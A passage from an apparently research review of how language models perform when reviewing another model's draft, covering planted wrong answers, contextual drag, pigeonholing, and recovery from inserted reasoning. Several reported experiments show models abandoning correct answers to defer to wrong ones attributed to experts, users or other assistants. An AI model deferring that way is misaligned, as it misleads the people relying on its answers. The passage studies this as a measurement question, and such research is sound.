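Ning and colleagues suggest that a draft program constrains a reviewer more than a multiple-choice answer does. A draft program includes choices about how to read the input, how to divide the code into functions and which algorithm to use, and a reviewer that edits the draft tends to keep them. In one of their examples, the reviewer kept a draft's fragile input handling and failed. With a multiple-choice question, a strong reviewer can ignore two weak reasons and start again. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on individual cases rather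 than an experiment that varied the draft's structure.

### Where the losses come from

The paper also counts how many questions showed each of the 16 possible patterns of right and wrong across the four conditions, which lets us separate the effect of correct drafts from that of wrong ones. In pair 1 on LiveCodeBench, Flash Lite's draft was correct on 533 problems. GPT-5-mini solved 516 of these with the real draft and 514 with the null draft, so the correct drafts made almost no difference. On the other 521 problems, where the draft was wrong, GPT-5-mini solved 368 with the real draft and 403 with the null draft, so the net loss of 33 programs comes from the wrong drafts.

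The same calculation for all the weak-to-strong runs gives the following counts of correct answers:

| Questions and pair | Draft correct: real vs null draft | Draft wrong: real vs null draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pair 1 | 106 vs 103 of 122 | 51 vs 45 of 76 |
| GPQA, pair 2 | 63 vs 63 of 66 | 110 vs 116 of 132 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 1 | 20 vs 11 of 57 | 71 vs 72 of 394 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, pair 2 | 29 vs 24 of 51 | 140 vs 156 of 400 |
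| LiveCodeBench, pair 1 | 516 vs 514 of 533 | 368 vs 403 of 521 |
| LiveCodeBench, pair 2 | 296 vs 298 of 300 | 527 vs 608 of 754 |

A strong reviewer gains little from correct drafts on GPQA and LiveCodeBench because it solves most of those questions anyway. This overlap limits G in the break-even formula. With the null-draft review as the baseline, about 95% of the drafts in pair 1 would have to be correct for their content to break even on LiveCodeBench. That figure could easily change because the gain from correct drafts is only two programs.

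Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for improvement, but GPT-5-mini gave a wrong final answer on 37 of the 57 questions that the draft had answered correctly. Many of those drafts may have been lucky guesses with unconvincing reasoning.

On GPQA, pair 1 doesn't fit the pattern, because GPT-5-mini did slightly better with a wrong real draft than with the null draft. Six questions are too few to conclude that wrong drafts helped, but a draft with the wrong answer letter can still contain a useful fact.

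The losses also grow with difficulty. These are the figures for pair 1 on LiveCodeBench:

| Difficulty | Problems | Wrong drafts | GPT-5-mini alone | Null draft reviewed | Real draft reviewed | Net programs lost to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 322 | 99 | 74.8% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 2 |
| Medium | 382 | 202 | 66.8% | 89.5% | 86.1% | 13 |
| Hard | 350 | 220 | 42.3% | 77.1% | 72.0% | 18 |

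Drafts are wrong more often on harder problems, which explains part of the trend. But if we attribute the whole loss to wrong drafts, the loss per hundred wrong drafts also rises, from about 2 programs on easy problems to 6 on medium and 8 on hard ones. So a wrong draft probably does more damage on problems that the reviewer also has difficulty solving.

A test with much smaller models had similar results. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) collected 290 cases in which a model of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed a programming problem eight times. Each model then got four more attempts under several conditions. The models solved 26 cases when they started afresh each time, but only 8 when they saw their own failed program and 11 when they also saw some generic bullet points. When the bullet points instead reported what had happened when the program ran, the models again solved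 26.

In this experiment the model receives its own output, so the result concerns wrong drafts and not handoffs between different models. The prompts with code were also longer, and İşcan does not claim that the code itself caused the harm. Still, unlike Ning and colleagues' design, the test includes the alternative of using the second call for a new attempt.

### What the scaffold effect measures

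Surprisingly, an empty function raised a model's accuracy by 26 or 43 points. Ning and colleagues propose that this stub turns open-ended problem-solving into a repair task, in which the reviewer fills in the missing parts and checks that the program reads and prints its data correctly.

Some of the effect may simply come from the wording of the prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a Python solution, while the review prompt asks the model to check a solution carefully, identify errors or suboptimal logic, and return a corrected and improved version. A model that reasons before it answers may also reason for longer when told to check carefully.

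Several results suggest that the direct prompt was causing avoidable failures. We would expect GPT-5-mini to do worse on problems that Flash Lite had failed to solve. After reviewing a null draft, it did, solving 96% of the problems that Flash Lite had solved and 77% of the others. Working alone, it solved about the same share of each, 60% and 62%. Its accuracy alone was lower on hard problems than on easy ones, so difficulty mattered, but many of its failures when working alone seem to have had another cause.

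In the last row of the programming table, GPT-4o-mini raised the accuracy of Gemini Flash's programs from 43.7% to 51.6%, although it solved only 28.2% of the problems on its own. A weak model could do this if some of the stronger model's programs had shallow faults, such as mishandled input or output. GPT-5-mini's much higher score on the public LiveCodeBench leaderboard is also consistent with a poor set-up for the solo runs.

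The details of the stub seem to matter little. Ning and colleagues tried an even emptier stub without the required function name, and accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 86.4% in pair 1 and from 86.0% to 85.1% in pair 2. This rules out the name as the main cause, but the benefit could still come from having any stub at all or from the wording of the review prompt.

The effect also depends on the model. It was +9.2 points for Flash Lite and −1.7 points (not significant) for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is an older model without a separate reasoning stage, so this difference would fit the idea that the review prompt triggers longer reasoning. GPT-4o-mini may also be too weak to complete the stub. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by testing a direct prompt with the same request for careful checking, by testing a review prompt with no draft, or by counting the reasoning tokens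 in each condition.

Comparing reviewing a draft with working alone is a more lenient test of the draft's usefulness, because any benefit from the review framing counts toward the review condition. Ning and colleagues give the same reason for calling the test conservative. On LiveCodeBench, reviewing a draft with harmful content scored 23 points higher than working alone.

In two other experiments, the solo and review prompts asked for the same form of output, and the large advantage of review over the stronger model alone disappeared in both. In Zhang and Shrestha's programming tests, the stronger model scored 3.5 points lower when it reviewed the weaker model's program than when it worked alone. These tests used a different benchmark, BigCodeBench, and models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. They also had no null draft, so a larger loss from content could have masked a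 modest scaffold benefit. But to mask a benefit of 26 to 43 points, the loss from content would have to be far larger than any that Ning and colleagues measured.

The other test used much stronger models. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and to GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it. Percentages of problems solved:

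| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 89.7 | 84.5 |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's result by 18.1 points, but Claude alone solved two more problems than this pipeline and cost about half as much. Re-solving therefore accounts for more than the whole gain, as it did for Gemini Flash on GPQA.

GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own programs, while Claude gained nothing from the same procedure. The re-solving effect is zero when a model reviews itself, so GPT-5.5's gain must come from the review prompt, the extra computation or something in the draft. A second pass can therefore help even when the output formats match, but the benefit depends on the model.

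GPT-5.5 solved 96 problems with Claude's drafts and 98 with its own, even though far more of Claude's drafts were correct. Ning and colleagues' results would lead us to expect it to do better with Claude's. A test with 116 problems could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the direct comparison between the two orders, Claude first or GPT-5.5 first, is not statistically significant either. The result is still hard to reconcile with the 25-point gain that GPT-4o-mini got from Gemini Flash's programs.

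### Models that reason longer, and reviewers that differ

Most of Zhang and Shrestha's results come from models with reasoning switched off. In a check on 500 mathematics problems, they switched it on for Qwen3-8B, which then solved 482 alone, up from 414. Reviewing another model's draft still lowered its accuracy by about 3 points. When the draft came from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B kept 93% of the correct answers that only it had found, up from 77% without reasoning, and it rarely adopted Llama's wrong answer. When the draft came from the stronger Qwen3-32B, it abandoned 21 of the 64 correct answers that only it had found, 14 of them for the draft's wrong answer. When both models in a pair could reason, they solved 96% to 98% of the problems alone, and accuracy after review was within a point of the stronger model's.

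Longer reasoning may therefore protect a reviewer against weak drafts more than against strong ones, but the evidence comes from one reviewer and one kind of problem. The reviewer's answers in this check also varied randomly between attempts, which could account for some of the losses.

Models with the same solo accuracy can differ in how well they review a draft. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 exam questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed Claude Haiku 5.5's drafts for the same questions, 786 of which were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 98 errors but made 122 correct answers wrong, leaving 762 correct. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 93 and made 66 wrong, leaving 813 correct. The re-solving effect, which is the reviewer's solo accuracy minus the draft's accuracy, is +1.7 points for both models. The rest of the change is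 −4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and +1.0 for GPT-5.4-mini.

Bui and Mai caution that their design can't isolate the effect of seeing the draft, because the models got one prompt for answering alone and another for reviewing. But both reviewers saw the same drafts, so the gap of 51 correct answers between them must come from how each model reviews.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) separates the effect of the draft from that of the reviser by having different models revise the same drafts in a text-revision task. It reports differences of 45 to 77 percentage points between two revisers working on the same failed drafts. Changing the source of the drafts made much less difference, at most 8 or 9 points in favour of another model's drafts, and none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple tests.

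The three-part split can't explain why two reviewers treat the same draft very differently. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) proposes instead dividing the reviewer's response into whether it accepts the draft and what it writes after that decision. These are hard to study separately with natural drafts, because the questions that tend to get wrong drafts are also the ones the reviewer is most likely to get wrong by itself.

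## Experiments that plant a wrong answer in the context

Researchers can separate the harm done by a wrong draft from the difficulty of the question by asking the same question with and without a solution they know to be wrong. The difference in accuracy is the loss from a wrong draft, L in the break-even formula.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks with a wrong draft in the context. They use the term "contextual drag" for both the fall in accuracy and the tendency to make errors like those in the draft. The tasks were four sets of competition problems (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Redux, CRUXEval-I, which tests reasoning about short programs, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro only on the competition problems because of the cost.

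### Choosing the drafts and the problems

The drafts were wrong solutions that models had actually produced. Cheng and colleagues first ran eight openly available models on every task without a draft. The three most accurate models on each task, its "anchor models", supplied the wrong solutions. This excluded weak drafts, which could lower scores for uninteresting reasons. An anchor model could also be one of the models under test, so the results mix self-review, where a model reads its own earlier errors, with handoffs, where it reads another model's.

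The researchers then kept only problems on which the anchor models had produced at least two correct and at least two wrong answers. A problem the anchors always solve provides no wrong draft to plant, and if they never solve it, the tested models probably score too low for a wrong draft to reduce their accuracy much. This left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, 132 of the 198 GPQA questions and 569 of the 2,629 in MMLU-Redux.

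The losses therefore apply to questions of medium difficulty, and they would be much smaller averaged over a whole benchmark. Qwen3-32B lost 30 points on the selected MMLU-Redux questions when every one came with a wrong draft. If the other questions were unaffected, its loss on the full set would be 6.5 points.

The prompt told the model to go through the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal mistake, and give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The model then had to write a complete solution and could reuse any sound ideas from the draft. Each model made 16 attempts at every problem in each condition.

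### How far accuracy falls

The first three columns of figures show the percentage of correct answers on the ten AIME 2024 problems. The fourth shows the change in percentage points after one wrong draft, as a simple average over the four competition sets, and the fifth shows the same change on GPQA.

| Model | Alone | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Change, four competitions | Change, GPQA |
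|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | −1.7 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | −2.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | −3.2 | not tested |
| Nemotron-7B | 67.5 | 53.1 | 58.8 | −13.0 | −16.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | −13.9 | −22.5 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | −14.4 | −17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 | −14.5 | −20.6 |
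| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | −15.9 | −23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | −33.1 | −30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 33.1 | 11.9 | 8.1 | −9.7 | −6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B | 21.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | −4.2 | −10.8 |

Each AIME 2024 score is out of 160 attempts, 16 at each of ten problems. With a wrong draft in the context, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83 correct attempts to 28, and GPT-5 fell from 142 to 141. Gemini 3 Pro had 158 correct attempts with or without the wrong draft, but dropped to 152 with two wrong drafts.

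The 10 to 20% drop in the paper's summary is in percentage points, and it fits the models in the middle of the table well. The two distilled models at the bottom lost fewer points on average, but they started with much lower accuracy. The larger Nemotron and Qwen3 models lost slightly more on the competitions than the smaller ones, so size alone did little to prevent the drop.

The proprietary models look much more robust, but the drafts they received came from weaker models. In Zhang and Shrestha's experiments, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on resisted a weaker model's drafts far better than a stronger model's, and no experiment here gave GPT-5 a wrong draft from an equally strong model. Six of the 12 competition scores printed for Gemini 2.5 Pro are also identical to those for Gemini 3 Pro, which may be a copying error, so small differences between these two models mean little.

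Adding a second wrong draft changed accuracy only modestly on most of the competition problems, but it often lowered accuracy a lot on other problems. Qwen3-32B solved 78.5% of the selected Game of 24 puzzles with no draft, 43.4% with one wrong draft and 25.5% with two.

Repeated sampling doesn't recover the lost accuracy. Given five attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-OSS-20B found the correct answer at least once for 83% of problems when it worked alone, and for 40% when it had a wrong draft in its context. The draft did more than add noise to the model's answers, because with noise alone, five attempts would have found more of the correct solutions.

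### How much of the loss comes from the instructions

The prompt asked the models only to think step by step when they worked alone, but it also asked for a strict check and a verdict when they had a draft. The measured fall therefore combines the effects of the wrong draft and the extra instructions. Ning and colleagues' null draft avoids this problem.

When Cheng and colleagues repeated the test without the instruction to verify, GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.3% on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft, instead of 17.5%. Averaged over the four competitions, a wrong draft lowered its score by 10.6 points without the instruction and 33.1 with it. The paper's most dramatic result therefore mostly reflects the effect of checking a wrong draft at length, rather than merely having one in the context.

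The instruction did not hurt every model. On GPQA, Nemotron-32B scored 49.4% with it and 39.4% without it, compared with 66.8% when it answered alone. Cheng and colleagues note that explicit checking can expose an error but also lengthens the response, which may itself lower accuracy. A control with a null draft, or with a correct draft from which the answer had been removed, would help show how much each effect matters.

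### Whether new errors resemble the old ones

A fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model copied from a wrong draft, because the draft could have distracted it instead. To test for copying, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, where a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four whole numbers, using each exactly once. Any solution can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join.

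The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one solution's tree into the other's. Each edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the wrong draft is

(8 − 2) × 4 + 6 = 30

The draft begins with (8 − 2) × 4, which already equals 24, but the answer must also use the 6. A model that reads the draft might answer (8 − 2) × 4 − 6 = 18. This is a new wrong answer, but its tree differs from the draft's only in the top label, so the distance is 1. A model that starts from scratch might find (8 × 6) ÷ (4 − 2) = 24, which is six edits from the draft: one deletion, one insertion and four label changes.

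Cheng and colleagues measured how far a model's answers to a puzzle were from a wrong draft, both when the draft was in the model's context and when the model saw the puzzle alone. On average, the answers given with the draft were clearly closer to it. The same was true when the context contained two wrong drafts and they measured the distance to the nearer one.

This is good evidence that models reuse the structure of a draft, but weaker evidence that the reuse causes their errors. The prompt allowed models to keep sound ideas, and an answer close to a wrong draft can still be correct. For example, changing the minus sign to a plus in the wrong draft 6 × 2 + 8 − 4 = 16 gives a valid solution with the same four numbers. Still, accuracy fell on the same puzzles where answers moved toward the drafts, with a drop of as much as 43 points for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the copying did some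 harm.

### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues changed the prompt to state several times that the draft's answer was incorrect and that the model must not copy it. They tested six of the open models on all eight tasks, and in 42 of the 48 combinations the model still scored lower than it did alone. This suggests that failing to notice the mistake is not the only cause of the loss.

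Five of the six exceptions were on MMLU-Redux, where Qwen3-32B rose from 70.6% alone to 80.5%. On a multiple-choice test, a warning gives the model extra information because it rules out one option. On GPQA, which is also multiple-choice, all six models scored lower than they did alone even with this help, although three were within 3 points.

Warning the models that the draft was wrong cut Nemotron-32B's average loss on the four competitions from 14.4 points to 5.4. The warning barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's loss, and it increased GPT-OSS-120B's from 13.9 points to 29.4. If GPT-OSS-120B had done badly because it trusted the draft too much, the warning should not have made it do worse. Together with the results on the instruction to verify, this suggests that something about the review prompt itself disrupts the GPT-OSS models.

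Cheng and colleagues also examined only those original runs in which the model had correctly labelled the draft incorrect by itself. In these runs, Nemotron-7B solved 83.1% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 67.8% alone, so a draft it had recognized as wrong may even have helped. GPT-OSS-20B, however, solved only 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems in such runs, compared with 51.9% alone.

This filter favours good results, because a model that finds the mistake is probably reasoning well in that run. This bias may explain part of Nemotron's apparent gain. It also makes the GPT-OSS-20B result more striking, since that model did badly even in its better runs. On the Game of 24, even after a model had rejected the draft, its answers were generally closer to the draft than those it gave when working alone.

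### Pigeonholing

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten tasks. They presented the wrong answer either as the user's suggestion or as something the model had said earlier in the conversation, but never as another model's work. They call the result pigeonholing, which includes both repeated mistakes and a narrower range of answers.

The paper reports that performance fell by 38 to 40%. For mathematics, it is possible to check what this means from the scores of three proprietary models on 43 problems about shapes in space:

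| Model | Alone | After two wrong replies of "its own" | After a wrong suggestion from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

Accuracy reportedly fell by 37% when wrong answers were presented as the model's own replies and by 39% when the user suggested them. These are relative changes, calculated for each model and then averaged. In percentage points, the average falls were 20 and 22. Individual models' falls ranged from 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, after its own supposed errors, to 29 points for GPT-4.1.

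For programming, Nam and colleagues report falls of 36% and 45% without stating whether these are relative or in percentage points. They are probably relative, because the test used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first attempt, and the starting scores were likely too low to fall by 45 points. Because of this selection, the result also does not apply to programming problems in general.

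In the mathematics and programming tests, the planted error was usually the model's own most common mistake. A model is presumably more likely to follow an error that it already tends to make. However, models also followed wrong options picked at random in the multiple-choice tests.

#### Repetition

Three small open models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, took six multiple-choice tests with a growing number of wrong replies in the conversation. Their average scores were 6 to 17 points lower after one wrong reply than after none, and 16 to 25 points lower after five. The paper reports these as relative drops of 10% to 42% after one wrong reply and 24% to 62% after five.

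The errors also became more uniform. A model choosing at random among three wrong options would pick the planted one a third of the time. For seven small models on GPQA, the planted answer accounted for 45% to 87% of wrong answers after two planted replies and 75% to 99% after ten. These results measure the effect of repeating the same wrong reply, and several different wrong drafts might have a different effect.

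Nam and colleagues conclude that a model's initial competence on a problem does little to protect it from a planted error. That fits GPT-4.1 and many of the small models, whose accuracy on a problem before the error was planted correlated only weakly with their accuracy afterward. But for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.74, so these two models tended to be more accurate after the error on problems they had solved reliably without it.

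#### Narrower answers from a correct example

A correct example can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In one programming problem, three cards labelled a, b and c lie in some order, and the program must decide whether a single swap can produce "abc". Claude Sonnet 4.6's own solution counted how many cards were out of place. When Nam and colleagues showed it a solution that listed all six possible orders with the answer for each, it repeated that solution exactly.

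They ran 50 attempts at each of five such problems. On the first three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3 and 27 different programs when it worked alone. When the same correct program appeared five times in its context as its own earlier reply, it wrote only one program for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected and wrote at least 38 different programs for every problem.

The small models' answers also became less varied on GPQA. Nam and colleagues measured the spread of each model's answers by their entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always picks the same option and 2 bits if it picks all four equally often. For Qwen3-4B, entropy fell from 0.78 bits without a planted answer to 0.15 bits after either two wrong replies or two correct ones. The drop alone therefore did not show whether the model had settled on the right answer.

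When several models are given the same draft and their answers are put to a vote, the answers vary less, so agreement among them is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, even if accuracy does not fall.

### Whether the stated source matters

The errors in *Pigeonholing* come from the user or from the model's own earlier responses, so they may not have the same effect as another model's draft. Several experiments keep the wrong answer the same and change only who it is attributed to.

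Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then added one sentence, such as "Another AI assistant chose option X", where X was the same wrong option each time. The table shows how often a model switched to X on questions it had answered correctly without the sentence.

| Model | Another AI assistant | Subject expert | Majority of people | Student |
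|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.3% | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1% | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% |

The expert had the most influence on every model, and another AI assistant had comparatively little influence on most of them. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first, so these rates may not carry over to models that reason before answering. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often a model switches to X for no reason, which makes the smallest rates hard to interpret.

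Following an expert can improve accuracy, which was 85% when the expert's option was correct and 49% without any claim. The source's stated reliability also affected how often some models switched to the wrong option. Gemma switched in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as correct 20% of the time, and in 58.6% when the stated figure was 90%. Qwen3-32B switched in about a quarter of cases either way.

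*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) reports an experiment that more closely resembles a pipeline. Models answered yes-or-no questions about medical, scientific and legal texts. The prompt then told them that another assistant disagreed, without giving reasons. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the prompt described the other model as just "another assistant" and 16.9% when the prompt said it specialized in the subject.

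The other assistant always contradicted the model, so its disagreement did not indicate which answers were wrong. All five models in the main test lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy when the specialist disagreed. By the same condition as in the Markov chain, a model that starts at 90% accuracy gains only if it changes its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it changes its correct ones.

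When both versions of the assistant gave the same two-sentence argument, the specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. Tang and Lin repeated this test on Claude-Opus-4.8, Gemini-3.6-Flash, GPT-5.6-terra and Grok-4.5, which are newer than any model in the two larger studies. The label raised these models' rate of changed answers by an average of 2.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 3.3). In a related test, all four models except Claude-Opus-4.8 were less accurate when a specialist disagreed.

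These effects of the label are much smaller than the effect of a rationale. In another of their tests, adding a rationale to the specialist's disagreement raised the rate of changed answers by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points. The amount of filler text also varied between those prompts, so the size of the rationale's effect is uncertain.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that models were similarly susceptible to plausible reasons. When one other model gave a wrong answer with an explanation written for that question, three models adopted it in 87%, 54% and 37% of cases.

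*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models are more likely to correct errors in outside text than in their own. It placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The 14 models tested, all openly available and without a separate reasoning stage, corrected the error much more often when it was in the user's message.

Tsui measured the share of corrections lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own reply. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is in the user's message and in 28% when it is in the model's own reply, the loss is 65%. The average loss over the 14 models was 64.5%. Many of the errors were very simple, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the two conditions differ in the position of the text as well as its supposed author. But a pipeline usually puts a draft in the user's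 message, where it may get more scrutiny than it would in the middle of the model's own answer.

In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model chose between its own earlier wrong diagnosis and a physician's correct one. It kept its own in about 70% of trials, whichever came first. Removing the labels that identified the source of each diagnosis made only a modest difference, so most of the preference seems to come from the content of the answer rather than the label.

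### Why a wrong answer misleads

The evidence supports at least three explanations, and they probably apply to different cases.

The first explanation is that models copy pieces of reasoning. The Game of 24 results support this most directly, because the answers stay close to the draft's structure even after a warning. Zhang and Shrestha's example also supports it, because Qwen3-8B worked out the correct limit of 31 but then used a list of primes that stopped at 29. Copying also explains why a correct example narrows a model's answers. But it can't explain why models repeat an option letter that came with no reasoning. They may repeat the letter because it is salient, or because they treat it as advice.

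Deference means giving weight to an answer because of who supplied it. It explains why changing only the description of the source changes how often models follow the answer. It does less to explain contextual drag, because Cheng and colleagues did not present the draft as an authority's work, and in some prompts they stated that it was wrong. Deference can also be a sensible policy. A model that has evidence that a source is usually right should sometimes abandon its own answer for the source's, and a planted error is a rare case where this policy fails.

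Finally, the model may not notice that the draft is wrong. This probably explains much of Nemotron-32B's loss on the competition problems, since it recovered most of that loss when the prompt told it that the draft was wrong. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) offers a possible reason. It cites earlier findings that when reasoning models check a whole solution, they usually restate its answer, whether or not it is right. Its own analysis found that checks on individual steps, made while the model was still working toward an answer, did correct errors. A model that receives a finished draft can at first only check the whole solution, which is the less reliable kind of check.

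But failed verification can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-OSS-20B did badly even when its verdict on the draft was right. For that model, the length and form of the review task may matter more than the verdict. Testing this would require running the same review prompt on the same problems with a correct draft, a wrong draft and a null draft.

### From planted errors to a working pipeline

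Experiments that plant errors measure only the harm from wrong drafts, but in a real pipeline many drafts are right. Cheng and colleagues also gave correct drafts for the same competition problems to GPT-OSS-20B, the model that wrong drafts harmed most, so we can estimate the net effect on that model.

| Problems | Alone | With a wrong draft | With a correct draft | Share of correct drafts needed to break even |
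|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 62% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 18.8% | 73.6% | 61% |
| HMMT 2024 | 40.2% | 13.3% | 70.3% | 47% |
| HMMT 2025 | 58.6% | 20.5% | 76.8% | 68% |

On the AIME 2024 problems, the three anchor models were right 72% of the time on average. If GPT-OSS-20B received their drafts at random, both right and wrong, it would score about 58%, 6 points more than it scores alone. The same calculation gives a gain of about 6 points on AIME 2025, 3 on HMMT 2024 and almost nothing on HMMT 2025. These estimates are rough because they assume that a draft has the same effect on every problem, although wrong drafts are most common on the hardest problems.

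So a model that loses 34 points when given a wrong draft could still gain accuracy from an ordinary mixture of correct and wrong drafts. The reviewed answers would still be less accurate than the drafts alone, at 58% compared with 72%, partly because GPT-OSS-20B gave a wrong final answer in 27% of the cases where the draft was correct.

The expected result is worse when the model reviews its own work. GPT-OSS-20B answers only 52% of the AIME 2024 problems correctly, below the 62% needed for review not to lower accuracy. In the Markov chain, it corrects 17.5% of wrong answers but changes 26.9% of right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy should therefore fall from 51.9% to about 46% after one review and 43% after two, and level off near 39%.

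Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems and then repeatedly revise its previous answer, with no planted errors. Averaged over 16 runs, accuracy fell gradually from one round to the next, a decline they call self-deterioration. With majority voting among separate solutions from the same model, accuracy instead rose steadily as the number of solutions grew.

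## Experiments that pass unfinished reasoning

A finished draft ends in an answer that the next model can adopt or reject, but reasoning that stops partway may not contain one. If a solution to the treasure-chest problem stops after correctly calculating that there are 140 rubies, the next model can build on that number but has no total to copy. If the unfinished reasoning contains a mistake, there may be no implausible answer to reveal it.

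Many of these experiments put the partial reasoning inside the downstream model's own reply, in the thinking before its answer, and the model continues the text as if it had written it. Tsui found that models correct far fewer errors there than in the user's message, so this placement may itself make bad reasoning more harmful.

### Recovering from a distraction

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of their two measures is recoverability, which is how often a model still reaches the right answer after misleading reasoning is inserted into its own. They took a question the model could solve and kept between none and 80% of the model's original reasoning. They then added a short transition and the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. A model that simply continued the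 inserted reasoning would solve the wrong problem.

The main comparison uses 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. With the distraction, the models solved 74.9% of them on average. These are the results for six of the models, in percent:

| Model | Solo accuracy, five benchmarks | Recovery, average | Recovery, distraction at the very start | Average recovery with first paragraph kept |
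|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 56.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 81.5 | 93.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 83.5 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 57.1 |

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best solo score of all 15 models but the second-worst recovery rate, while the small Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time. On programming problems, the average recovery rate was 59.1%, but the three models with the best solo scores recovered in only 41% to 48% of cases.

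Most models did worst when the distraction came before any of their own reasoning. Reasoning models tend to begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suspected that this keeps the later steps on track. When they preserved the first paragraph of the model's reasoning, average recovery rose for 12 of the 15 models, even though the prompt already contained the question.

The inserted text is about a different problem, so the test measures whether a model returns to the original one. A pipeline probably needs a model to find mistakes in a serious attempt at the right problem more often, and that is a different skill. The source of the inserted text made little difference. When Li and Goyal took it from five other models, recovery changed by less than 5 points for 14 of the 15 models tested.

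### Building on a stronger model's opening steps

Guidability is how often a model solves problems it can't reliably solve alone when given the start of a stronger model's reasoning. For each model, Li and Goyal chose problems that it had solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave it the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B. The five best models could not be tested because they failed too few mathematics problems.

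On the mathematics problems that all ten remaining models had failed, guidability ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. Even these scores may overstate how much the guidance helped, because a problem counted as failed even if a model solved it once in eight attempts without guidance.

The average was higher, at 26.7%, on each model's own set of failed problems. But 18.6% of the guiding texts already contained the correct answer, and the models didn't always use it. Given 80% of the guide's reasoning, R1-Qwen-1.5B succeeded in 43.0% of cases, although the answer was present in 46.2%.

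There is some evidence that unfinished reasoning helps by more than revealing the answer. When R1-Llama-8B received only the first fifth of the guide's reasoning, it succeeded in 20.8% of cases, and that portion contained the answer in 5.4%. If it had copied every one of those answers and solved one in eight of the other problems unaided, it would have succeeded in about 17% of cases.

Li and Goyal also gave guidance on problems that the models always solved alone, and every model still scored above 98%. They conclude that the low scores reflect the models' limited ability, not the unfamiliar style of the guide's text. The check shows that good guidance from another model does little harm, but the models could have solved these problems without using it.

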